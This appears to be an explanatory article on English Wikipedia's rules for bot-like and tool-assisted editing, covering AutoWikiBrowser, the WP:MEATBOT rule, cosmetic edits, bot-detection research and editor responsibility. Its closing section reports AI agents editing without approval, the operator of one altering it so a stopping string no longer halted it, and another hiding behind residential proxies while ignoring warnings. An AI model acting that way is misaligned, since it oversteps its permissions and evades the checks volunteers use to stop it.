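The example also leaves little time for looking anything up. If the editor spends two minutes finding the source of a quotation, that takes as long as sixteen ordinary pages at 7.5 seconds each. That pace may be reasonable for replacing one template with another on pages with the same layout, but it is much too fast for deciding whether "Micheal" is a mistake.

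John of Reading made 1,550 edits over three weeks in August 2024 while working through misspellings that begin with S, only slightly more than the imaginary editor made in one afternoon. The comparison gives some idea of how long context-sensitive work can take when a person decides what to do on each page. It doesn't measure his speed, because he doesn't give his hours, and he described that particular list as "ridiculously inefficient".

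### Automatic mode and stopping a run

AWB also has an automatic mode that saves changes without waiting for a click. On English Wikipedia, only accounts in the bots section of AWB's approval list can use this mode, and a bot needs approval from the Bot Approvals Group. The list had 80 bots in April 2024, according to Wikipedia's AutoWikiBrowser page.

Nobody has to approve each diff in this mode, so the trial before approval needs to reveal any bad rule. A trial works well for a rule that behaves the same way every time, but it helps less if the program itself malfunctions.

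That appears to have happened in December 2019, when an AWB bot blanked about 160 articles before the task stopped. The operator described the incident in a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator. After undoing the damage, the operator restarted AWB and ran the same task on the same articles, and none were blanked. The operator had seen the fault before on unrelated tasks and suspected that it came from leaving the program running for long periods. Another user had seen it twice. A person approving each edit would almost certainly have stopped at the first blank page, because the diff would have shown all the article's text being removed.

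The operator suggested that AWB should detect when it is about to blank a page and stop. Other editors also need a way to stop a run they see going wrong. Wikipedia's main AWB page lists no feature that halts the program when someone leaves its user a message, but an administrator can block the account.

### The rules of use and the approval list

According to Wikipedia's AutoWikiBrowser (AWB) page, users are responsible for every edit and are expected to review each one as they would an edit made by hand. They must not make controversial changes without first seeking consensus. If someone objects to a large-scale change, the AWB user has to show that consensus exists or get it. Under the rules, Wikipedia's advice to "be bold" in ordinary editing doesn't justify mass editing.

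Controversial changes aren't always easy to spot in advance. John of Reading stopped replacing "thru" with "through" after someone reverted him, and concluded that the task needed a person familiar with both American and international English. He put another correction, "followup" to "follow-up", on hold after a revert and asked for opinions, but nobody replied. He has also left many words alone because some dictionaries accept them. He left "tracklisting" alone because he decided the spelling was so common that changing every instance would be disruptive.

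The rules also forbid insignificant edits, generally those with no noticeable effect on the page readers see. Many of AWB's general fixes would be insignificant if saved alone, so they should normally accompany a more useful change. English Wikipedia's bot policy covers such cosmetic edits more broadly.

Editors who are not administrators must apply to join an approval list, called the CheckPage, before they can edit with AWB. According to Wikipedia's requests for permissions page, this approval is not a true user right like rollback, although administrators grant it in much the same way. Applicants generally need more than 250 non-automated edits to articles, or 500 article edits in total. Under *Requests for permissions/AutoWikiBrowser/Administrator instructions*, they should also have a strong understanding of English and reasonable editing experience. Administrators may make exceptions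 for someone who needs the program for a specific purpose.

Anyone can use AWB to build or compare lists of pages without approval, since this doesn't change the wiki. Administrators can edit with it automatically. In April 2024, 860 administrators and 1,691 other approved users had permission to edit with AWB, though the number actively using it may have been much smaller.

Editors who repeatedly abuse the rules can lose access to AWB without warning. Access depends on having one's name on a list, so an editor who is removed can no longer use AWB but can still edit by hand.

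Other wikis set their own conditions for using AutoWikiBrowser. Wikimedia Commons, which stores images and other media for Wikipedia, keeps a separate approval list and normally requires at least 200 edits. Under its rules, users should also avoid editing too fast and consider a bot account if they regularly make more than a few edits a minute.

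## The rule that holds fast human editors to bot standards

English Wikipedia's rule on bot-like editing applies to people who edit quickly or on a large scale, whether or not they use software. It consists of three short paragraphs in Wikipedia's bot policy. Editors usually call it by its shortcut, WP:MEATBOT, where "meatbot" means a person who edits like a bot.

The May 2024 text of the rule covers when an editor must stop and when a process needs approval as a bot. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that editors were still citing the rule in 2026, when some argued that it already covered AI agents and others pointed out that an agent can edit at a human pace.

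### What the rule asks of an editor

The rule begins with the principle that human editors should pay attention to their edits and not sacrifice quality for speed or quantity. This applies to every edit a person makes, including those typed by hand. But editors can't see whether someone else was paying attention, so carelessness is hard to prove.

The next sentence avoids this difficulty by looking at the edits themselves. It applies in a dispute when two conditions hold:

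- the edits are high-speed or large-scale
- they are contrary to consensus, or they cause errors that an attentive human would not make

If both conditions hold, it is "irrelevant" whether a bot made the edits, a person made them with a script, or a person made them with no software.

Either speed or scale is enough to meet the first condition, so somebody who changes thousands of pages over a year can fall under the rule without ever editing fast. The rule doesn't cover a few bad edits made slowly, which other editors can handle as usual by reverting them and explaining why.

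Under the second condition, an editor can break the rule without making any mistakes, for example by accurately making the same change on 500 pages after the community has decided against it. Errors are judged by whether an attentive person would make them, and attentive people are sometimes wrong. Almost anyone reading the sentence would notice that a find-and-replace rule had turned the name "Louisa" into "Louisiana", but an attentive editor could get an obscure date wrong when two reference books disagree about it.

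The policy sets no acceptable error rate for people, although the community may accept one for an unsupervised bot. Read literally, the rule could cover a single mistake in ten thousand edits. That would be harsh, and the rule also calls the editing in question "disruptive", which suggests a pattern of errors or a refusal to deal with them.

The method of editing is irrelevant only "for the purpose of dispute resolution". It still matters when editors decide whether a task needs bot approval, and it affects what an administrator may do. Administrators can block an unapproved bot at once, but disruptive bot-like editing must stop "or the user may end up blocked". The most natural reading is that the editor gets a chance to stop first, though the policy doesn't guarantee a warning.

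A bot's operator has to repair any damage the bot causes, but the passage on bot-like editing only requires the editor to stop. Undoing several hundred edits can take longer than making them, especially if other people have since changed the same pages.

Under the policy, editing quickly, "particularly for a short time", is not disruptive by itself. This protects someone who clears a small backlog in a burst of correct edits, but it seems to give less protection to someone who keeps up the same pace for days, even if the edits are just as good. The policy doesn't explain why duration matters, but a likely reason is that a long, fast run fills watchlists and leaves other editors no time to check the edits. The requirement that bots run slowly enough for review probably has the same purpose.

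### Why the rule ignores the method

The editor Anomie explained the rule's history in an October 2011 discussion preserved in *Bot policy/Archive 25* (2011), an archive of the bot policy's talk page. The rule was a response to users whose edits looked like the work of a badly written bot. When others complained, these users derailed the discussion by claiming to have made every edit manually. Anomie wrote that it didn't matter whether the culprit was a poor bot or "a human failing the Turing test", a reference to Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person by conversation.

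Editors could defend themselves by claiming to have edited manually, which others could seldom disprove because a person can type the same mistake into fifty pages and a program can pause between edits. Once the method no longer mattered, editors could discuss the quality of the edits, which anyone can check from the diffs.

Anomie was replying in a thread about whether the rule was pointless because nobody could enforce it. The editor who started the thread pointed to a long-running dispute about another user. Headbomb answered that the dispute was a matter for the Arbitration Committee, the elected editors who issue binding decisions on conduct disputes. Hellknowz added that one case couldn't settle whether the rule was useful, and that even if nobody could enforce it, that wouldn't be a reason to remove it.

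Hellknowz's last point is weak, since a rule that nobody can enforce mostly restrains people who would have behaved well without it. Anomie's account is a better answer. A ban on secretly using a bot would be the hardest thing to enforce, and under the rule nobody has to prove that an editor used one. Editors still have to agree that the edits were bad and persuade an administrator to act, which can be difficult when the person who made them is popular or has done a lot of useful work.

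Applying the rule regardless of how edits are made also closes a way around the approval process. If human accounts were exempt, a bot operator waiting for permission could run the task from an ordinary account. One complaint in *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2*, a case before the Arbitration Committee, was that an operator had made high-speed, bot-like edits from his main account while a request for his bot was pending.

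### When a process needs approval as a bot

Speed, volume and a lack of human involvement can make assisted editing count as running a bot, but the policy gives these factors no weights. A person who spends three months reading and correcting 5,000 pages edits a high volume, but works slowly and is closely involved. Someone who clicks through 200 pages in ten minutes edits far fewer pages, but at one every three seconds, and it is doubtful how involved they are in each edit.

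The method therefore matters here, although it doesn't in a dispute about bad edits. This is probably because there are no results to judge before a large task begins, so the Bot Approvals Group has to consider how the editor plans to work. After the task has gone wrong, anyone can look at the results.

The group rules only on the process. It has no authority over operators or their behaviour, which the policy leaves to the ordinary channels for resolving disputes. If the group tells an editor that a task is only assisted editing, the editor doesn't need a bot account but can still be blocked for careless edits.

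Automated editing needs no prior approval if it affects only the operator's own user pages and isn't otherwise disruptive. This exemption fits the general concern with the effect on other people.

### The numbers in the policy

The norm for bots is twenty edits a minute, which is one every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. Operators can set a bot to slow down automatically when Wikipedia's servers are busy.

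A human editor can't assume that twenty edits a minute is a safe speed. Under the policy, bots without a bot flag should edit more slowly than flagged bots, because their edits are visible in watchlists. A person's edits have no flag either, so at twenty a minute they are likely to bother other editors more than an approved bot's edits at the same rate.

Urgency also affects what speed is reasonable. In the policy's examples, reverting vandalism should happen quickly, while renaming categories can wait. These examples concern bots, but the same reasoning applies to people. A Huggle user who makes ten good reverts in a minute spares readers ten damaged pages, whereas an editor who updates ten category names in a minute gains little from working that fast.

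Creating pages is the only activity for which volume alone can make approval necessary. The requirement once covered only articles, but the community later extended it to "content pages", broadly the pages meant for readers. These include most visible categories, uploaded files and portals, which are introductory pages for a broad subject. The policy's only figure for "large-scale" creation is an informal one of 25 or 50 pages.

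| Activity | Number in the policy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Editing by an approved bot | 20 edits a minute, by norm | Going faster needs explicit approval |
| Creating content pages with full or partial automation | "More than 25 or 50" suggested, no definition adopted | Large-scale creation needs bot approval |
| Creating redirects or maintenance categories in a bot-like way | None | No formal approval by default, but the rule on bot-like editing applies |
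| Other assisted editing | None | More speed, more volume or less human involvement makes bot status more likely |
| Cosmetic edits that a person makes in a bot-like way | None | Others may consider them disruptive |

Approval is one of several conditions for creating articles in bulk. The Bot Approvals Group may also require the editor to consult the wider community and the volunteers who look after the subject. Since a community decision in 2022, most mass-created articles must cite at least one independent, reliable source that plausibly covers the subject in depth. An editor can create pages in small batches, or put drafts in a holding area where people review each one before it becomes an article. This may win more support, but the editor still needs approval.

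In 2022 editors also considered amending the mass-creation rule. The people who closed the discussion first found that the proposal "technically passes on the numbers" (*Arbitration Committee/Requests for comment/Article creation at scale/Closing statement*), but later clarified that there was no consensus robust enough to change the bot policy. Opponents had objected that human editing lay outside that policy's scope and that nobody had properly defined "mass creation". Some supported the idea in spirit but thought the proposal too vague.

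The objection about scope was only partly right. The bot policy does contain rules for people, including the one on bot-like editing. But that rule mostly deals with editing that has already caused trouble, whereas an approval requirement stops people before they begin. The approval requirement is more restrictive, so it is reasonable to want a clearer threshold for it.

### Cosmetic edits

A cosmetic edit changes a page's source text without altering anything that readers or maintainers can see or use. Bots should normally make such changes only alongside a substantive one, which is also the rule for AutoWikiBrowser. A human editor who makes purely cosmetic changes in a bot-like way may also be disruptive.

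Editors may object even to harmless edits because each one adds an entry to the page's history and may appear on many watchlists. If forty people watch a page and each takes five seconds to check that an edit only removed a space, the edit has used more than three minutes of volunteers' time. A thousand such edits would use about 55 hours.

Some edits that look cosmetic count as substantive. The policy treats removing blank lines between list items as substantive because it changes how a page works for some readers, such as those who use a screen reader. Adding a date to a "citation needed" notice is also substantive because maintainers use the dates to track old problems. The policy makes an exception for correcting "egregiously invalid HTML", such as a tag that opens as superscript and closes as subscript, even if browsers display the page correctly without the repair.

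A change that readers can't see may also do harm. In 2011 the editor Jc3s5h objected on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page to a bot that replaced the code for Greek letters with the letters themselves. The code for a capital alpha names the letter, but the character looks identical to a Roman "A", so the next person to edit the page might not know which it was. Jc3s5h warned that calling the change cosmetic would let bots make it whenever they made a substantive edit to the same page. By May 2024 the policy listed such changes among those that normally need human attention.

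#### Detecting cosmetic edits with software

In March 2012 Dirk Beetstra suggested on the same talk page that a program could have the wiki render the page before and after a proposed edit. If the two results matched, the edit was cosmetic and the program should skip it. Hellknowz thought this was inefficient because it took two extra requests to the server for every page, and said a decent programmer could keep track of the changes anyway. Avoiding cosmetic edits was mainly a problem for AutoWikiBrowser users, who didn't fully control what the program changed.

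Jarry1250, another editor, thought a second or two per page was acceptable and had just added an option to AutoWikiBrowser that skips pages where the only changes are cosmetic. Hellknowz pointed out that anyone could disable the checkbox in the program's source code within minutes. Jarry1250 replied that the option only meant operators could no longer defend cosmetic edits as "not preventable", and that the community otherwise had to trust operators.

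Such a safeguard won't stop someone determined to evade it, but it helps careful editors and makes it harder for careless ones to blame the program. As Beetstra recognised, the comparison is imperfect because some cosmetic edits slightly change the code the wiki sends to a browser without really changing what the reader sees.

#### The dispute over font tags

The same uncertainty caused a much larger argument in February 2023, when the editor Scottywong opened a discussion about MalnadachBot on Wikipedia's forum for policy questions (*Village pump (policy)/Archive 179*, 2023). The bot ran on AutoWikiBrowser and fixed "lint errors", technical faults in source text that MediaWiki detects and lists. According to Scottywong, its operator had asked for approval to fix one outdated kind of tag, and the member of the Bot Approvals Group who approved the request had widened the task to cover all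 lint errors.

The bot went on to make millions of edits. One of the most common replaced the outdated HTML `<font>` tag with a modern equivalent. People had often used `<font>` to colour their signatures, so the bot edited discussions that nobody had touched for ten years or more. These changes filled the watchlists of editors who had once signed with the tag.

Scottywong argued that the edits were cosmetic because every major browser still displayed the old tag properly. Jonesey95 replied that they helped administer the encyclopedia, since each repair took a page off MediaWiki's list of more than three million errors. Jacobolus suggested changing the software to stop listing them. Other editors pointed out that the tag had been officially discouraged since 1997 and obsolete since 2014, so browsers could stop supporting it at any time.

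They also disagreed about how bad that would be. Scottywong expected old signatures to lose their decoration and nothing worse. Jonesey95 described white text on a black background turning into black on black. When Jacobolus asked for a real example, Jonesey95 gave one and said it had taken thirty seconds to find. Jacobolus was happy for a bot to fix those signatures but saw no reason to edit tens of millions of other pages.

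Jacobolus had the stronger argument in this exchange. The invisible text was a real risk, but it justified only a small task aimed at the affected signatures. The point about maintenance lists is harder to dismiss, because the policy counts some invisible maintenance as substantive. But if every entry on an automatically generated list qualifies, the people who write the software can make any cosmetic change count as substantive by adding it to the list.

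The exception for "egregiously invalid HTML" had the same wording in May 2024 as when Scottywong quoted it, and still didn't mention outdated tags. A person who replaced those tags by hand on thousands of pages would therefore face the same argument, without a bot flag that lets other editors filter out the edits.

### Three invented cases

An organisation moves its website, and an editor uses AutoWikiBrowser to update the address in 150 articles, making 25 edits a minute. Every new link works, and nobody would want the edits reverted.

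She edited faster than the norm for bots, but that norm doesn't apply to her, and speed alone isn't disruptive. However, she spent only 2.4 seconds on each page, including loading time, which is barely enough to notice that a diff looks like the one before it. The edits were correct mainly because her replacement rule was correct. The duty of attention arguably required more of her, but the dispute clause doesn't apply without errors or a breach of consensus.

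If she kept up this pace for two hours a day for a week on a similar task, she would make 21,000 edits. Even if they were all correct, the speed, volume and lack of involvement would make the process look like a bot, so she should ask the Bot Approvals Group before starting.

A second editor sets out to change every "Dr. Suess" to "Dr. Seuss". He edits ten articles a day by hand and has changed 600 after sixty days. Thirty of those changes are wrong, because the articles are about people whose name really is Suess.

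He used no software and didn't hurry, but 600 articles is probably large-scale, and someone who read the sentences would have noticed that many were about a scientist. The rule can therefore apply to him, and he has to stop. If he had changed only twelve articles, the rule wouldn't cover his edits, however careless they were.

The answer is less clear if his mistakes were in quotations. Suppose a letter-writer misspelled the author's name and the article reproduced the letter accurately. An attentive person who didn't check the source could easily make the same "correction". The policy doesn't specify how much an editor must check to count as attentive. It seems fair to expect more checking for text in quotation marks, because they show that the words are someone else's.

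A third editor believes that Wikipedia's style guidance discourages small flags beside people's nationalities, so she writes a script to remove them from 800 biographies. She changes 300 in an hour, and the script does what she intended on every page, but two people then ask her to stop.

If editors had already agreed to keep the flags, her edits are contrary to consensus and she must stop, even though they contain no errors. If the guidance clearly supports her, she may well be able to resume after pointing to it. The case is difficult if nobody has discussed the question. Two objections show that people disagree, but they don't establish a consensus against her.

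If she were using AutoWikiBrowser, its rules would require her to demonstrate or obtain consensus once someone objected to a large-scale change. She is using her own script, so she has only the bot policy's advice to make sure in advance that people want the edits. She should still stop, because removing the flags isn't urgent and waiting a few days would inconvenience her very little. If she continues and then loses the argument, somebody will have to restore flags to 800 articles instead of 300.

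### Whether so open a standard is fair

An editor can't work out in advance exactly when the rule applies. "Large-scale" has no numerical threshold for ordinary edits, and other editors decide what "an attentive human" would have done only after the damage is done. Two administrators could look at the same run of edits and disagree. This matters because editors may be blocked under the rule and should be able to know beforehand what will lead to a block.

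A request to the Bot Approvals Group is supposed to resolve doubts, but the comments and any trial take time. Someone with 200 pages to fix could spend longer waiting than editing. Many people in that position will presumably make the edits without asking or leave the pages alone.

A fixed speed limit would be clearer but would penalise the wrong editors. With a limit of ten edits a minute, the editor who updated 150 links would break it despite making no errors. Somebody correcting spelling at six edits a minute would stay within it, but if 5% of those corrections were wrong, two hours' work would produce 36 errors in 720 edits. The man who changed ten articles a day would be far below any plausible limit. A careless editor could also set a script to run just below the limit, then cite compliance as a defence when people complained.

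A limit on the number of edits would work somewhat better, because mistakes take more work to fix when there are many edits. But it would still treat an editor who spent three months reading carefully the same as one who clicked through the same number of edits in an afternoon.

The open standard is therefore the better basis for telling someone to stop. Its vagueness does less harm there than it might seem, because another editor's objection serves as a warning, and someone who stops to discuss it has a good chance of avoiding a block. The case for it is weaker when editors must decide whether they need approval beforehand, because no one has objected yet and they have only three unweighted factors to go on. A rough figure could help at that stage if it were treated as a prompt to ask rather than a limit. The suggested figure of 25 or 50 already offers something similar for new pages, but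 there is no equivalent for changes to existing ones.

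## Telling human, tool-assisted and bot edits apart

Editors can apply the rule on bot-like editing without knowing how somebody made the edits, but they often want to know. Patrollers like to set routine work aside, and administrators treat unapproved bots more strictly than people. Researchers who study how volunteers write need to leave out what programs wrote. The text of an edit rarely shows how it was made, so other people have to rely on marks that the editor, the tool or MediaWiki added, or look for patterns across many edits.

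### Bot accounts and the bot flag

A bot's separate account is the most useful sign of a bot edit, because its name appears on every edit the program makes from that account. The bot flag hides those edits from the default view of recent changes, but anyone can choose to show them, and they stay in each page's history.

The bot flag controls what people see, so it is an incomplete list of bots. According to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), wikis often remove the flag from bots that have stopped running. Some approvals groups also withhold it from bots they approve so that the bots' edits appear in recent changes.

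Researchers therefore combine several lists of bots. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) used four: accounts with the bot flag, accounts that once had it, a list of unflagged bots kept by volunteers, and a category meant to contain every Wikipedia bot. The category listed 2,164 bots, but the researchers could find account numbers for only 1,710. They thought some of the others might never have visited English Wikipedia, and they didn't expect even the combined list to be complete.

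Searching for account names that contain "bot" is quicker but much less reliable. Ahamed, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of Wikipedia’s special tags and their implications*, tried this on accounts that had used Twinkle. The first five names included RobotGoggles and NinjaRobotPirate, and only one of the five belonged to a registered bot. Five names are far too few to estimate an error rate, but after seeing them the researchers switched to the category of known bots. They therefore counted any bot missing from that category as a human.

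### Temporary flags for people

Some wikis let a person temporarily keep their own repetitive edits from filling recent changes. An administrator adds the person to a group, usually called "flooder" or "pseudobot", and MediaWiki then treats their edits as a bot's. A request for such a "flood flag" on English Wiktionary, Wikipedia's sister dictionary project, was filed on Wikimedia Phabricator and linked to a vote in May 2010. The flag would carry the right to "be treated as an automated process (bot)", and administrators would be able to add and remove it.

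A flood flag hides a user's edits from people who watch recent changes. This spares them clutter, but they are also the people most likely to notice a mistake early. The flag can also distort edit counts, because someone who typed every change by hand may show up in the data as a bot. On English Wikipedia, a manual bot serves much the same purpose as a flood flag.

### Edit summaries and change tags

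Assisted edits normally come from a person's main account without a flag. The most common sign of a tool is a short link that it adds to the edit summary. On English Wikipedia, for example, Huggle's link contains "WP:HG".

Around the start of 2017, an analyst on Wikimedia Phabricator used these links to find out which patrol tools people were using. In 30 days, 52 editors had made 23,447 edits with STiki on English Wikipedia, or about 450 each. Igloo, another patrol tool, accounted for 74 edits. Huggle was harder to count across languages because its link was different on each Wikipedia. The analyst couldn't count edits made with Real-Time Recent Changes because the tool left no mark on them. As many as 5,246 people had installed it on English Wikipedia, though many of them may have been inactive.

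A change tag is a label that MediaWiki stores with the edit, which makes it easier to search for than text in an edit summary. MediaWiki adds some tags itself, such as those that record which editing interface a person used, and adds others afterwards, such as the tag for an edit that was later reverted. Twinkle, AutoWikiBrowser and other tools supply their own tags, and editors add a few by hand. Ahamed and colleagues found 301 tags on English Wikipedia in May 2025.

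Editors can also filter recent changes and watchlists by tag to pick out AutoWikiBrowser edits and check them together. This partly makes up for the missing bot flag, provided the edits carry the tag. On recent changes, the filter goes back only 30 days and shows at most 500 edits, so researchers query copies of Wikipedia's database instead.

Those copies have a serious gap because the tags came into use long after the tools did. Ahamed and colleagues searched old edit summaries and contribution lists by hand and found Twinkle in use in February 2007, but the earliest edit with a Twinkle tag is from September 2020, more than thirteen years later. The delay was nearly twelve years for AutoWikiBrowser, about eight for STiki and seven and a half for Huggle. A graph drawn from the tags alone would show Twinkle arriving in 2020 and spreading at once, although thousands of its edits were already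 more than a decade old.

Wang, Ahamed and Matthews (2026), in *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata*, found that people apply even recent tags inconsistently, and sometimes in ways that don't match the tags' descriptions. In several cases, a human editor was the first to use a tag that the researchers had classed as bot-only. They treat tags as "directional signals" and advise against using them for high-stakes decisions about who or what made an edit.

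### Counts of tool-assisted edits

The best counts cover single tools, and they differ in period and method.

| What was counted | Figure | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twinkle edits, English Wikipedia | 9,788,150 | September 2020 to June 2025 | Change tag |
| AutoWikiBrowser edits, English Wikipedia | 43,022,284 | From January 2018, end date not stated | Change tag |
| STiki edits, English Wikipedia | 23,447 | 30 days, around the start of 2017 | Link in edit summaries |
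| Bots' share of Wikipedia edits | About 15% | Published in 2026 | Figure from earlier research |
| Bots' share of Wikidata edits | 52% | Published in 2023 | Wikimedia Foundation statistics |

The Twinkle figure works out at roughly 170,000 edits a month. Ahamed and colleagues attributed about 7.2 million of the edits to human editors and only 12 to official bots. They couldn't classify the remaining 2.6 million or so, about 27%. This happens when an account can't be reliably identified, for example after a change of name.

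The AutoWikiBrowser total of 43 million edits comes from *Decoding Wikipedia's Metadata*, a table of tags also from Clarkson University. It is the largest total for any editing tool here and the easiest to misread, because both people and bots apply the tag. An unknown share of those edits had no person approving them one by one.

Bots are better documented. The table gives their share of edits as 15%, and *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia content automatically, puts it at up to 16.5% on English Wikipedia. Geiger and Ribes reported a very similar 16.33% in 2010, but both newer figures come from earlier studies, so the agreement doesn't show that the share has stayed the same. The much higher figure for Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts, comes from *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge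 Graph Construction* (2023). Programs can add facts to a database more easily than sentences to an article.

Adding up the tool totals and dividing by all edits would give a nearly meaningless figure for the share of assisted editing, because years of early tool use have no tags, some tools leave no mark, and an edit with several tags can be counted more than once. Gilbert and Zachry combined several methods when they studied tool-assisted work on English Wikipedia in 2015. A review by Warncke-Wang, Keegan and colleagues (2015), in *OpenSym 2015 report; PageRank and wiki quality; news suggestions*, noted that finding such edits might require inspecting and labelling them by hand. Nobody can do that for millions of edits, but labelling a random sample of a few thousand would give a usable estimate for a particular month.

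### How unmarked tool edits distort research

Researchers often study human editing by removing the edits of known bots and treating the rest as the work of people. Johnson and Lescak (2022) warned in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that on English Wikipedia, the remaining edits include a large number of small maintenance edits made with AutoWikiBrowser and Twinkle.

One of their examples is software that corrects grammar. Developers can train it on pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, assuming the pairs show how people improve each other's writing. Suppose an AutoWikiBrowser user fixes the same misspelling on 5,000 pages with a single rule. The training data then contains 5,000 examples of one decision about spelling. A model trained on them will probably be good at correcting the errors on volunteers' typo lists, overestimate how common those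 errors are, and learn less about awkward sentences that somebody had to rewrite from scratch.

Johnson and Lescak suggest removing repeated material from training data or giving it less weight. A program can detect the same replacement on thousands of pages from the text alone, so nobody needs to know which tool made the edits.

Studies of editors are harder to correct. The average STiki user in the 2017 count made about 450 edits in a month, most of which probably took a few seconds each. A study that measured effort by number of edits would rank that person far above someone who spent the month writing three long articles. Researchers could correct for this by measuring hours or words instead, but only after realising that a tool was involved.

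### Finding bots by timing and behaviour

Even if an account has no bot flag, its pattern of activity may reveal that a program runs it. People edit in bursts, with long breaks for sleep and work. *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing* (2013) measured each account's longest break between bursts over 32 days. Many accounts without a bot flag had no break longer than a couple of hours, and the study excluded them as likely bots.

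The test can misclassify someone who edited for one afternoon and never returned as a bot, because that person has no long break either, as the study acknowledged. A program that its operator switches off at night would pass as human.

*Bot detection in Wikidata using behavioral and other informal cues* (Hall, Terveen and Halfaker, 2018) describes a machine-learning classifier trained to find unflagged bots on Wikidata. The classifier used an account's behavior, including how often it edits and how much its edit comments vary. A program might save an edit every four seconds with the same comment, whereas a person's timing and wording usually vary. After formally testing the classifier, the researchers examined editing sessions by "anonymous" contributors, who have no account that could be flagged as a bot.

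They reported a ROC-AUC of 0.985, which means the classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human about 98.5% of the time. They also reported a PR-AUC of 0.845, where a perfect score is 1. PR-AUC summarises what share of the flagged cases really are bots as the classifier is set to catch more of them.

The second number is lower because it depends on how rare bots are. In an invented case, bots produce 1,000 of 100,000 editing sessions. A detector that catches 90% of the bot sessions and mislabels 2% of the human ones will label 900 bot sessions and 1,980 human sessions as bots. It scores very well on the first measure, yet about two-thirds of the sessions it labels as bots are human. Hall and colleagues did well on the stricter measure, but a score of 0.845 still allows many false alarms at some settings. Some apparent false alarms may also be correct,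 since a test that relied on accounts' bot flags would count an unflagged bot as a person.

These methods are least reliable for people who edit with semi-automated tools. An AutoWikiBrowser user writes one edit summary for the whole run and may save a page every few seconds, so both of the signs mentioned above point to a bot even if the person reads every diff. Reeves and Simperl consider it an open problem to separate such edits from fully automated ones, which is one reason they reviewed published research instead of trying to identify automated edits on Wikipedia. An account with a high score is therefore worth investigating, but the score is a poor reason to block it.

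Hall and colleagues also confirmed that activity by unflagged bots significantly distorted the picture of human behavior on Wikidata in some of their analyses.

### An AI agent at a human pace

The older marks and the timing tests were not designed for language models. Wang and colleagues found that editing with generative AI remained largely untracked in early 2026. Ahamed and colleagues have proposed new tags for it, such as "llm-generated" for text that a model wrote and "llm-verified" for human edits that someone checked with a model. Such tags help only if the software adds them automatically or the editor is willing to disclose using a model.

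In March 2026 a new account called TomWikiAssist edited English Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several more. It belonged to an AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. The model was Anthropic's Claude, running through a program called OpenClaw. The Wikipedian reports that the agent edited about as fast and as much as a person, so its speed attracted no attention. On 6 March the volunteers who review new articles flagged its prose as AI-generated.

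The agent then added a notice to its user page disclosing that an AI agent operated the account, and promised to verify its own sources. One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature that stops Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

Blocked users can normally still edit their own talk page, and several days later the agent used its page to answer a question about its purpose, naming the person who supposedly ran it. An editor tried the stopping string again, but this time it did not work. The editor later found evidence in the project's public code that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts. The agent also posted a complaint about the editors' conduct and then lost access to its talk page as well.

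#### When it started and why it was blocked

Reports differ on how long the agent had been editing. *The Wikipedian* dates its first edits to the first week of March, which would mean patrollers noticed it in less than a week. In a blog post of 12 March, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), the agent claimed to have been editing "for weeks". *The Wikipedian*'s date is more believable, because a language model can easily misstate its own history. The account's public list of contributions would show when it started.

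According to Gizmodo, editors blocked the agent's account for running an unapproved bot. The agent's blog described the block as fair and said that somebody had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles itself and saved changes without human approval. This is consistent with what its operator, a technology executive, told the news site 404 Media. He said he let the agent edit on its own because he thought Wikipedia lacked some important material. He also admitted that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience, so the blog is weak evidence that the agent had grievances of its own.

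English Wikipedia's guideline against using language models to write article text came later, on 20 March, and was not a reason for the block. The agent had also broken a narrower rule, already in force, against generating whole new articles with AI.

#### Whether the rule on bot-like editing applied

Editors had been discussing AI agents on the village pump forum since mid-February, and more than 36 people eventually took part. Some argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covered agents, since it applies whatever technology a person uses. Others replied that an agent doesn't need to edit fast or in bulk to cause concern, and can easily imitate a person's pace.

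The second group had the better reading. The rule applies regardless of method, but only when the editing is high-speed or large-scale, and TomWikiAssist's editing seems to have been neither. The only evidence against this is the agent's remark on its blog that it had been "editing at scale". If that was accurate, the rule could have applied, because some of the new articles went against an existing community decision.

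Nobody needed the rule on bot-like editing in this case, because administrators can block an unapproved bot however slowly it edits. The agent's admission that it was a program made the case easy. If it had denied this, editors could have suspected it but not proved it. The rule avoids that problem when someone makes 500 bad edits in a day, but it helps little with an account that makes six plausible ones.

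One editor in the discussion thought it made no practical difference whether TomWikiAssist was a real agent or a person pretending to be one, since editors would respond the same way. That is a sensible approach to deciding on a block. The same editor also thought that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that edited Wikipedia undetected, which is a harder problem to address.

On 19 March, editors reported a less cooperative account, HermeneuticMind, to the administrators' noticeboard as a suspected agent. It was adding language-model text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through household connections and make its origin hard to trace. The account stopped editing without any public confession, and an administrator blocked it. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, issued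 a statement about unapproved edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had run.

Writing style gave away both of the March accounts, but it is an uncertain sign. People who use a chatbot to polish their own writing can produce the same phrases as an agent, and an operator can instruct an agent to avoid them. Checking whether the cited sources support the text is more reliable, but it takes reviewers much longer than recognising a familiar style.

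## Who answers for an edit that a tool proposed and a person approved

On English Wikipedia, the person who saves an edit answers for it, even if software found the page and wrote the change. The AutoWikiBrowser user manual opens with a warning that users take "full responsibility for any action" they perform with the program, and that they may lose access to it or be blocked if they misuse it. Twinkle's documentation uses the same phrase. Wikipedia's page on RedWarn, a browser-based patrol tool, says users are responsible because they have "the chance to review every action".

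Holding the user responsible by default is inconvenient for the user but makes things easier for everyone else. Someone who finds a mistake can contact the account named in the page history without first working out whether the program, a shared list of rules or the user's judgment was at fault. The user also has a reason to read the diff, since they can't defend a bad edit by saying that AutoWikiBrowser suggested it.

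Being responsible for an edit can mean having to explain it, repair it, or take the punishment if it was bad. Wikipedia's rules are much clearer about explanation and punishment than about repair.

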